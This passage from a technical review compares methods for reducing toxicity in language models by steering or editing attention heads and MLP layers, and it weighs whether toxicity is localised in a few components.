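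These shares are rough estimates. Fluency also falls when text becomes awkward but not gibberish, and awkward text can still be toxic. For the probe heads in Mistral-7B on ToxiGen, the formula predicts a score of 0.1003, but the measured score is 0.1331. But if toxic outputs were more likely to break than harmless ones, breakage could explain more than the table shows. Rescoring only the outputs that the judge rated fluent would give a better estimate.

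Any method can lower its toxicity score by steering harder, so a fair comparison has to hold text quality constant. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, a 2026 study of four language models, found a consistent trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. The two measures can't simply be added together because, as *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) points out, toxicity lies between 0 and 1 while perplexity has no upper limit. Researchers therefore compare toxicity at similar perplexity, or perplexity at similar toxicity.

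The sweep allows one such comparison for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox. Steering 18 PNS heads at an $\alpha$ of 10 gives a fluency score of 1.24 and a perplexity of 14.53, close to the 1.25 and 14.95 of the probe heads in the main test. The toxicity score is 0.2975 for the PNS heads and 0.3785 for the probe heads. This gap of 0.0810 is more than five times the one in the main test, so at about equal quality PNS looks better than Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests. But this is one model on one dataset, and the probe heads were tested at only one setting. A full test would vary $\alpha$ for both sets of heads and plot toxicity against fluency.

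### The effect on arithmetic

Steering might also damage abilities that have nothing to do with toxicity. Wang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, giving the models eight worked examples before each problem. At the settings they list for detoxification, every model solved fewer problems:

| Model | $K$ and $\alpha$ | No steering | PNS heads | Loss in percentage points |
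|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 and 5 | 51.4% | 46.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 36 and 5 | 75.0% | 71.5% | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 and 5 | 64.3% | 59.7% | 4.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18 and 5 | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.5 |

On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B loses about one in eleven of its correct answers and Vicuna-7B about one in eight. Wang and colleagues call the loss minimal and cite a score of 48.4% for LLaMA-3-8B, but that score comes from a run with 18 heads, half as many as in their main tests. Vicuna-7B's main ToxiGen score matches a run with 36 heads, a setting they never tested on GSM8K.

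The losses are unlikely to be due to chance, because accuracy fell in all 24 steered settings, and in every model it fell further with each increase in $K$ or $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PNS heads are largely separate from the heads responsible for reasoning. To support that, they would need to show that steering other heads does more harm, but they report no GSM8K results for random heads or probe heads.

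A good GSM8K score doesn't guarantee that the model can still write coherent text. Mistral-7B with 18 heads and an $\alpha$ of 5 still solves 57.3% of the problems, although most of its ParaDetox outputs at that setting are gibberish. The worked examples may help the model stay coherent on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also don't specify which dataset the steering vectors for GSM8K came from, so those vectors may have been weaker.

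### What the human raters found

Two of the researchers did a blind rating of LLaMA-3-8B's outputs on 20 prompts from each dataset. Steering the PNS heads gave about one fewer toxic output in 60 than steering the probe heads, and about three fewer than leaving the model unsteered. The raters disagreed about toxicity on 13% of the outputs, or about eight in 60, so their ratings can't show which heads are better to steer.

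The agreement rate of 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who each called a random fifth of the outputs toxic would agree 68% of the time.

Human raters found the steered text slightly less fluent, giving 1.89 to the unsteered model, 1.79 to the PNS heads and 1.75 to the probe heads. GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores overall but showed no loss with the PNS heads. Its average for LLaMA-3-8B over the three datasets is 1.46 both without steering and with the PNS heads.

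The rating instructions weaken the blinding. Their example of a fluent output, a polite complaint about someone's behaviour, is identical to one that Wang and colleagues publish elsewhere as a success of their method. One example of a non-toxic output closely resembles another published success. Researchers who knew these examples might have recognised the style of the steered text.

It is also unclear how many outputs were rated. The instructions specify 60 ratings in total, but 60 prompts and three methods give 180 outputs. The average toxicity ratings don't fit 60 outputs per method. They don't fit 20 per method either, because they would then be multiples of 1/40, and they aren't.

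### Steering only where the text looks toxic

ITI steers the selected heads at every token, even when the model is solving a maths problem. Some researchers have tried to reduce the side effects by steering more selectively, but their experiments don't test PNS because they mostly steer the residual stream instead of individual heads.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, decide separately for each number in the residual stream's vector whether to change it. In Gemma-3 4B, the vector has 2,560 numbers. Their software changes a number only if it passes two tests:

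- **Separability.** The number has to differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples. Fereidouni and colleagues measure this with the AUC, where 0.5 means no difference, and require a deviation from 0.5 of more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 5,000 examples of each kind, the AUC must be below about 0.46 or above about 0.54.
- **Current value.** At each token, the software compares the number with two normal curves, one fitted to the toxic examples and one to the non-toxic ones. It steers only if the toxic curve is higher at that point. If the toxic values average 5 and the non-toxic ones average 3, with equal spread, it steers only when the current value is above 4.

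For number $d$ of the vector $h$, the update is

$$h_d \leftarrow h_d + \alpha\, g(h)\, s_d\, m_d(h)\, v_d$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $s_d$ and $m_d$ are 1 if the number passes the respective test and 0 otherwise. The factor $g$, between 0 and 1, depends on the whole vector and comes from one of two older methods. CAST switches steering on or off at each token, and DSAS scales it with a probe that estimates how toxic the context is.

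Fereidouni and colleagues generated 10 continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts and tried many values of $\alpha$. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity rate achieved within two limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, could fall by at most 3%.

| Method | Toxic outputs, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic outputs, Qwen-3 1.7B |
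|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with both tests | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with both tests | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the gain comes from checking the current value. With DSAS, this check alone gives 1.26% for Gemma-3 and 1.86% for Qwen-3, so adding the separability test made Qwen-3's result slightly worse. Fereidouni and colleagues tuned the separability threshold on the same combination that produced the 0.48%, but this probably matters little, since thresholds from five to nine standard deviations gave between 0.40% and 0.70%.

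However, their budget measures harm to Wikipedia text and exam questions, not the quality of the continuations. A method that steers only in toxic contexts could leave Wikipedia text untouched and still turn the continuations of toxic prompts into gibberish. Wang and colleagues measure the fluency of the continuations, so a complete evaluation would combine the two approaches.

The software could also apply the test of the current value to the PNS heads. In LLaMA-3-8B, these 36 heads output 4,608 numbers per token, and the software could leave unchanged any number that already looks non-toxic. If the drop in the GSM8K score then disappeared, it would be a side effect of constant steering, not a sign that these heads also do arithmetic.

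### Steering a random share of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach, steering the model at each token with probability $p$. The steering direction combines ten features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These ten features differ the most between toxic and harmless prompts.

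In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma-2 2B, the average toxicity score fell by 0.122 with $p$ at 0.1, by 0.237 at 0.5 and by 0.263 at 0.9. Perplexity and repetition in Gemma-2 2B rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens kept the text more fluent.

Lowering $\alpha$ might work just as well as randomly skipping tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at the value they had chosen for steering every token, and found that the effect on behaviour levels off as $\alpha$ grows. They also describe $p$ and $\alpha$ as partly interchangeable, since steering fewer tokens works best with a larger push at each one. To show that random skipping has an advantage of its own, they would need to compare it with weaker steering at every token, with both methods reaching the same toxicity score.

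Their safeguards against broken text made a larger difference. After each push, the software rescales the vector to its original length and limits how far it can move in the steering direction. It also makes the model less likely to repeat words. On part of the Gemma-2 2B test, these measures cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Rescaling the vector and limiting the push could be added to CausalDetox without changing how it selects heads.

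### Comparing methods within a perplexity limit

CircuitSteer also uses sparse autoencoders, but it steers several layers at once. It selects features in neighbouring layers that are active together and point in similar directions, then averages them within each layer to make a steering vector. Saadatinia and colleagues compared it with eight other methods, including ITI on 20 attention heads. They divided each method's perplexity by that of the unsteered model and accepted only settings with a ratio between 0.01 and 1.5. Of these, they chose the setting that lowered the Detoxify score most, ignoring falls below 0.02.

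| Model and prompts | ITI: fall in toxicity | ITI: perplexity ratio | CircuitSteer: fall in toxicity | CircuitSteer: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.119 | 1.12 | 0.113 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Jigsaw | 0.027 | 1.04 | 0.072 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RealToxicityPrompts | No valid setting | | 0.128 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Jigsaw | 0.077 | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.60 |

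Steering a few heads is thus competitive in some cases but fails in one. The differences are uncertain because each test used only 50 toxic prompts. CircuitSteer's fall of 0.113 on Gemma-2-2B has a lower confidence limit of 0.050, and its fall of 0.034 on Llama-3.1-8B is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The lower perplexity limit is also very permissive. A ratio of 0.12, which Saadatinia and colleagues accept in one of their further tests, would lower a model's perplexity from 13 to 1.6. At that level the next token is almost certain, as in repetitive text. They used a fluency judge and read outputs to choose the limits, but a perplexity ratio alone can't show whether a particular method's text is good.

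The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate both toxicity and fluency. Contrastive activation addition, a common method that adds the average difference in activations between two sets of examples to the residual stream, reduced toxicity the most only where fluency dropped sharply. CircuitSteer preserved more fluency. On harmless prompts, it raised the median perplexity of Gemma-2-2B from 27.5 to 30.4, while two single-layer versions of contrastive activation addition raised it to 41.8 and 46.0.

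CircuitSteer still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 82.4% to 80.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.6% to 22.0% for Gemma-2-2B, and both models lost about three percentage points on MMLU. The GSM8K losses are smaller than those in CausalDetox, but the models and steering strengths differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more selective.

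## Whether toxicity is located in a few heads

Steering a few heads can make a model less toxic even if toxicity isn't located in those heads. Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated this problem for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Once they optimised the edits, randomly chosen heads worked as well as heads chosen with linear probes. Their result weakens the steering evidence in CausalDetox but not the masking evidence. Researchers studying toxicity itself have located it in MLP layers, small groups of heads, or both, partly because they change different things and measure toxicity differently.

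### Random heads do as well when the edits are optimised

CausalDetox steers models with inference-time intervention (ITI). Wang and Veitch applied ITI to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1,024 heads. As in the original ITI study, they aimed to get truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions.

They began with the usual steering vectors, each the difference between a head's average outputs for true and false answers. They steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, then 16 random sets of 16 heads, and tried a range of strengths for each. Steering the heads chosen by probe accuracy worked much better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

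Wang and Veitch suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the same activations determine both which heads to steer and how to steer them. A probe is accurate when a head's outputs for true and false answers are far apart, and the difference between those outputs is also the steering vector. If the outputs hardly differ, the vector is mostly noise, and steering with it will have little effect even if a better vector at the same head would work well.

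They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training objective is IPO (identity preference optimisation), a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. For a question $x_i$ with a true answer $y_i^+$ and a false answer $y_i^-$, training minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

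where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability and $\pi$ the edited model's. The two logarithms measure how much more the edit has favoured the true answer than the false one. The constant $1/(2\tau)$ is the target for that difference, and it stops training from pushing the model ever further. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the target is 1, so the odds of the true answer against the false one should grow by a factor of about 2.7. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the factor is about 148.

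To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch adapted LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix and leaves the matrix itself unchanged. In the rank-1 version, the addition is the product of two vectors. Let $z$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one list of 4,096 numbers, and let $W_O$ be the matrix that maps them to the residual stream. The edited layer adds

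$$W_O\big(z + (a^\top z)\, b\big)$$

to the stream instead of $W_O z$. Here $b$ acts as the steering vector, and $a^\top z$ sets how strongly it applies at each token. Wang and Veitch fixed $b$ at zero for every head outside the chosen set and trained the rest.

When they trained every layer without this restriction, the model's answers scored almost the maximum for truthfulness and informativeness, far higher than with ITI. Editing only the 16 probe heads worked about as well. But editing the random heads was often just as effective, even though those same heads had seemed irrelevant with the usual vectors. The success of editing the probe heads is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

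Wang and Veitch also trained one head at a time, because sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom. They drew 24 heads at random, and for 5 of them, training that head alone was as effective as training the whole model. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work alone, though with only 24 draws the number could plausibly be between 70 and 430.

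This is likely because all heads add to the same residual stream, so a well-chosen vector can influence later layers when added at any of many heads. The edit therefore shows that the added signal has an effect, but it doesn't show that the head normally supplies that signal.

The probe heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what a model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they don't consider this rigorous evidence either. The same could be true of heads with high PNS scores, since those scores also come from fixed sentences rather than the model's own text.

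### Why the random heads in CausalDetox don't settle the matter

Steering random heads in CausalDetox also had little effect, but every steering vector in that test was based on average differences, so the test resembles the one that initially misled Wang and Veitch. Steering the random heads might have had little effect only because their vectors were short. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a tiny average difference may point in a direction that is mostly noise.

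To answer the objection, researchers would have to train a vector for each set of heads with the same objective and compare toxicity at equal fluency. PARATOX has pairs of preferred and rejected sentences, but IPO would also need a prompt for each pair. If vectors trained for random heads reduced toxicity as much as vectors trained for the PNS heads, a high PNS score would only show that a head is easy to steer with a simple vector. The score would still be useful to a developer who wants to avoid training, but it wouldn't show where toxicity is located.

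### An earlier result on editing facts

Researchers had already found a mismatch between where a model seems to store something and where it is best to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. The software adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
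2. It copies internal vectors from the normal run into the noisy run, a few neighbouring layers at a time.
3. The layers that restore most of the right answer's probability count as the place where the model holds the fact.

They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP layer. The success of the edit is $(p'-p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit.

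Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better where the tracing effect was stronger, although they should if tracing identifies the right place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the layer that ROME normally edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

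ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. But they report similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets, so ROME's high success rate is unlikely to be the whole reason. They also designed a version of the editing task that closely resembles tracing. In that version, the tracing effect did predict success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

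This study concerns facts and MLP layers, not toxicity and attention heads. It is still relevant to PNS selection because it suggests that even a method that tests causes directly, such as causal tracing, may fail to identify the best place to steer. Causal tracing changes the model's computation, while the PNS score is calculated without changing it.

### What a defender of PNS selection can reply

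The best reply is that masking provides different evidence from an optimised edit, which adds a signal that the head may never produce on its own. Masking adds no such signal, so any fall in toxicity has to come from losing what the heads normally do. Wang and Veitch themselves say that the strongest standard for localisation would be showing that a location is "unique, or at least necessary", and masking tests whether it is necessary.

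In CausalDetox, masking the PNS heads lowered toxicity more than masking the probe heads. That difference can't be explained by the fact that optimised edits can work well even on random heads. But Wang and colleagues didn't mask random heads, and most of the toxicity remained. The test therefore supports the claim that the PNS heads contribute to toxic text, but not the stronger claim that toxicity is located in them.

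A defender can also question how well Wang and Veitch confined their edits. They restricted the vector $b$ to the chosen heads but let $a$ cover every head in the layer, so the edit at a random head can depend on information from its neighbours, possibly including heads with accurate probes. Even the edit at a single head has 4,224 adjustable numbers, 4,096 of them in $a$. Wang and Veitch mention a version with a constant strength, which would remove this dependence, but preferred the flexible one because they wanted the best possible edit. Random heads might do less well with a constant strength.

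The objection is also based on one model and one behaviour, truthfulness, which may involve more of the model than toxicity does. An insult may depend on fewer words than a correct answer. Wang and Veitch anticipate this and argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on the behaviour. Their example shows that edits can succeed without localisation, so a successful edit alone can't prove localisation for any behaviour. That is logically correct, but toxicity could still be more localised than truthfulness.

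### Studies that place toxicity in the MLP layers

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that look innocent but lead GPT-2-XL to write toxic text. They found evidence of "toxic memories" in the model's early MLP layers. Editing these layers lowered the share of toxic outputs from 62.86% to 28.61%, but raised perplexity on the same prompts from 78.18 to 106.06.

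As a comparison, Das and colleagues edited randomly chosen early layers. This also reduced toxicity, but it raised perplexity more than deleting the memories they had located. Their evidence for localisation is therefore that editing the layers they selected raises perplexity less, not that other layers have no effect on toxicity. The effect of the random edits fits the pattern that Wang and Veitch found.

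Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared MLP and attention layers directly in five models with one to three billion parameters. One of their methods, Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing (TRNE), looks for layers where toxic sentences produce larger gradients than neutral ones. It then edits the matrix $W$ that produces the layer's output. Let $\mu$ be the average input to this matrix on toxic sentences, and let $\delta$ be $\mu$ minus the average on neutral sentences. Leaving out a limit on the size of the edit, the new matrix is

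$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

The edited layer subtracts about $\alpha\delta$ from its output when the input resembles $\mu$ and leaves the output unchanged when the input is at right angles to $\mu$.

Beniwal and Singh measured the effect with PolyGuard, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. Editing MLP layers lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention layers alone raised the share by 4.6 and 3.6 points. They conclude that MLP layers encode toxicity more directly, and that disrupting attention may trigger refusals that PolyGuard counts as unsafe.

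The attention result is weak evidence, because the edit probably didn't subtract the toxic direction. The input and output of $W$ use different coordinates, so the edit has to multiply $\delta$ by $W$ before subtracting it from the output. Beniwal and Singh describe doing this only when the input and output have different dimensions, as in an MLP. They describe the attention matrix as square, so by their account the edit subtracts $\delta$ without first multiplying it by $W$.

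Suppose, for example, that $W$ swaps two numbers. A toxic difference of (1, 0) in the input then becomes (0, 1) in the output. Subtracting (0, 1) would remove it, but subtracting (1, 0) leaves it in place and changes the other number. The attention edit may therefore have disturbed the model without targeting toxicity.

The changes are also small relative to the noise. PolyGuard rated 37.8% of the unedited Llama-3.2-3B's outputs as unsafe in one run and 39.8% in another. The percentages in the main results table are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 outputs per condition. The standard error of a difference would then be about 3 points, so the increases of 4.6 and 3.6 points could be chance. The gaps between the MLP and attention edits, 11.0 and 9.2 points, would be less likely to be chance.

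Unlike PolyGuard, a second classifier, LlamaGuard, rated the outputs as safer after the attention edits. The two classifiers' ratings differ even on unedited models, where LlamaGuard rated only 2.2% of Llama-3.2-3B's outputs as unsafe. Beniwal and Singh attribute the difference to PolyGuard penalising refusals, but the instructions they print for PolyGuard treat refusal and harm as separate questions. Both classifiers also cover categories such as privacy and elections, so a change in the unsafe rate isn't necessarily a change in toxicity.

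Their other method, Meow2X, measures how much each layer's average activations differ between toxic and neutral prompts and adds up the absolute differences. The largest differences were in MLP layers 1 to 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in the later attention layers in Gemma-2 2B. These sums depend on activation size, so a component with outputs ten times larger scores ten times higher for the same relative difference. Like a probe, the method also measures how layers respond to toxic text, not whether they produce it.

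In their results, Beniwal and Singh describe toxicity as dispersed across attention and MLP layers and hard to localise, but in their conclusion they suggest that it is localised rather than distributed. They edited whole attention layers, and a layer may contain some heads that promote toxicity and others that suppress it. A poor result from editing a layer therefore doesn't rule out a useful result from editing a few of its heads.

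### Inverting heads in Mistral

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) found more support for locating toxicity in heads. They looked for heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct that push the model towards toxic words. The matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores contains one vector for each token, and they tried to reconstruct each head's output from the vectors of toxic words alone. Their algorithm picks the word vector that best matches the head's outputs across many prompts, fits it, and repeats the search on what remains, typically 50 times. A head ranks high if toxic words account for a large share of the variation in its output.

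The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1 and used a RoBERTa-based classifier to count toxic completions. They compared the result with 10 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer but included none of the top heads. In the table, 1 is the count without intervention, and the figures for the random sets are medians. RealToxicityPrompts contains text from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity contains prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

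| Heads inverted | RealToxicityPrompts: chosen | RealToxicityPrompts: random | Engineered prompts: chosen | Engineered prompts: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Inverting 32 heads, or 3% of the model's heads, removed a third of the toxic completions in one test and half in the other. Toxic words that the researchers had not used to choose the heads also appeared 28% and 44% less often. Inverting only 8 heads didn't change how often those words appeared on RealToxicityPrompts.

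This comparison with random heads is better than the one in CausalDetox because every head undergoes the same operation, so no head is disadvantaged by a short or noisy steering vector. But the test doesn't show how well the random heads work with trained edits, which is what Wang and Veitch would ask.

Inversion also goes further than masking, because a head that normally makes an insult more likely then makes it less likely. The fall in toxicity therefore combines the loss of the head's contribution with a push in the opposite direction. Basile and colleagues measured toxicity in two ways in this experiment but did not measure fluency, so damaged text may account for some of the fall. On RealToxicityPrompts, they also told the model to complete the text without saying "anything nice", and some of the inverted heads may have helped it follow that instruction.

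*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, restates the same experiment rather than independently replicating it.

### DART and ToxIn

Another way to find toxic heads dates from 2024, when Pettyjohn, Hudson and colleagues, in *Mind Your Manners*, applied a tool called Attention Lens to GPT-2 small. A lens is a trained decoder that translates a vector from inside the model into scores for the words it makes more likely. Attention Lens has one for each head. The researchers used the lenses in two procedures:

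- **DART** (Degenerate Attention Response Tracking) lists the 50 words that each head favours most while the model processes a toxic prompt, and counts how many are in a dictionary of toxic words. Heads with high counts are the suspects.
- **ToxIn** (Toxicity Intervention) combines the vectors of the toxic words found in a suspect head and subtracts a multiple of the result from that head's output.

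This lowered the toxicity score by about 29.1% and raised perplexity by 5.2%. The researchers reported no test with random heads. The 144 lenses had 5.5 billion parameters in total and took about 1,440 GPU-hours to train, even though the model is one of the smallest still used in research.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (August 2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced much smaller lenses that also work on MLPs and the residual stream. They repeated the search on GPT-2, LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. In the 8B model, toxicity seemed concentrated in a few heads. The top five accounted for about 35% of the toxic words that DART counted, and head 24 in layer 23 ranked first with every type of lens and every training seed.

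Switching off the top 15 heads in the 8B model lowered toxicity by 16.7% and hardly changed perplexity. Switching off 15 random heads raised toxicity by 5.2%, averaged over three draws. But the result depends heavily on the lens. Heads chosen with three other lenses changed toxicity by −7.3%, −0.8% and +0.4%, even though all of these lenses agreed on the strongest head and on at least three of the top five. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 16.7% may be partly due to chance.

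In the 70B model, the top five heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic words. In a test with just 40 prompts, switching off the top 15 heads lowered toxicity by 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for random heads. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the chosen heads were no better than random ones and that removing heads works only when toxicity is concentrated enough. The comparison with the 8B model is not quite fair to the 70B model, because 15 heads are only 0.3% of its 5,120 heads, compared with 1.5% of the heads in the 8B model.

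The researchers also subtracted a toxic direction at six kinds of location in GPT-2 and the 8B model, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 10%. In GPT-2, subtracting it from the input to the attention blocks worked best and removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as the original method of changing individual heads. In the 8B model, this had almost no effect. Subtracting the direction from the MLP outputs worked best in that model and lowered toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as changing heads.

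These MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxicity under the lenses. The MLP inputs showed strong signs, but editing them increased toxicity. Across the six kinds of location in the 8B model, the correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of the edit was −0.43, which could easily be chance with only six points. The examples still show, as Hase and colleagues found for facts, that a behaviour may be hard to change in the place where it is most visible.

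The best place to edit may not be where toxicity arises. An edit to the MLP output or the residual stream acts on a vector of 4,096 numbers, while an edit to a single head's output in the 8B model acts on 128. The larger edit may work better because it can alter more of the model's signal, even if the toxicity arises elsewhere.

### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in almost every respect:

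| Study | Model | Toxicity measure | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | Detoxify | Masking 36 heads | 16.4% lower score |
| Basile and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | RoBERTa classifier | Inverting 32 heads | 34% and 51% fewer toxic completions |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small | Toxic-BERT | Subtracting toxic words from a head | 29.1% lower score |
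| Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2026 | LLaMA-3-8B | Toxic-BERT | Switching off 15 heads | 16.7% lower score |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2026 | LLaMA-3-8B | Toxic-BERT | Subtracting a toxic direction from MLP outputs | 34% lower score |
| Das and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Share of toxic outputs | Editing early MLP layers | From 62.86% to 28.61% |
| Beniwal and Singh | TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B | PolyGuard | Editing MLP layers | 6.4 and 5.6 points lower |
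| Beniwal and Singh | TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B | PolyGuard | Editing attention layers | 4.6 and 3.6 points higher |

The seemingly conflicting results for random heads can all be true if the choice of heads matters for simple interventions and matters much less for optimised ones. Random heads did badly with simple interventions in CausalDetox, in Mistral and in LLaMA-3-8B, and with simple vectors in Wang and Veitch's first experiment. They did well only with trained edits, which no study in the table applied to random heads.

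The findings on heads and MLPs are also mostly compatible. Removing a few heads from LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity by about a sixth in two separate studies that used related classifiers. MLPs could still contribute much of the toxicity, since a behaviour can depend on both. Only one study reports that editing attention made toxicity worse, but its edit is doubtful and its two classifiers show changes in opposite directions.

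However, the two studies of LLaMA-3-8B may disagree about which heads matter. With the lens that Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend, the toxic words came almost entirely from heads in the second half of the model, by a ratio of 167 to 1. The head that Wang and colleagues plotted is in the first half, in layer 9 of 32. One head is weak evidence about the other 35, but the two methods do measure different things. DART finds heads that push the model towards toxic words, while a head can get a high PNS score just by responding to toxic sentences. DART also depends on a dictionary, so it is better suited to swearing than to the coded hostility in ToxiGen. Comparing the two lists of heads would show whether the methods agree, and switching off the heads on each list with the same prompts would show which contribute more.

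Researchers disagree about the effect of model size. Beniwal and Singh conclude that larger models are easier to detoxify with targeted changes, while Pettyjohn and colleagues found toxicity spread more thinly in the 70B model than in the 8B one. Beniwal and Singh tested five models from different families, none larger than about three billion parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran a small test on two models from one family, but covered a much wider range of sizes. Their finding also fits the weak effect of steering in Vicuna-13B.

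The best location also differs between models. Pettyjohn and colleagues used the same procedure on GPT-2 and LLaMA-3-8B, so a difference in method can't explain this. Each result may contain some noise, but noise alone probably wouldn't make the location that worked best in one model have almost no effect in the other. Anyone who wants to reduce toxicity by changing a few components would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model.
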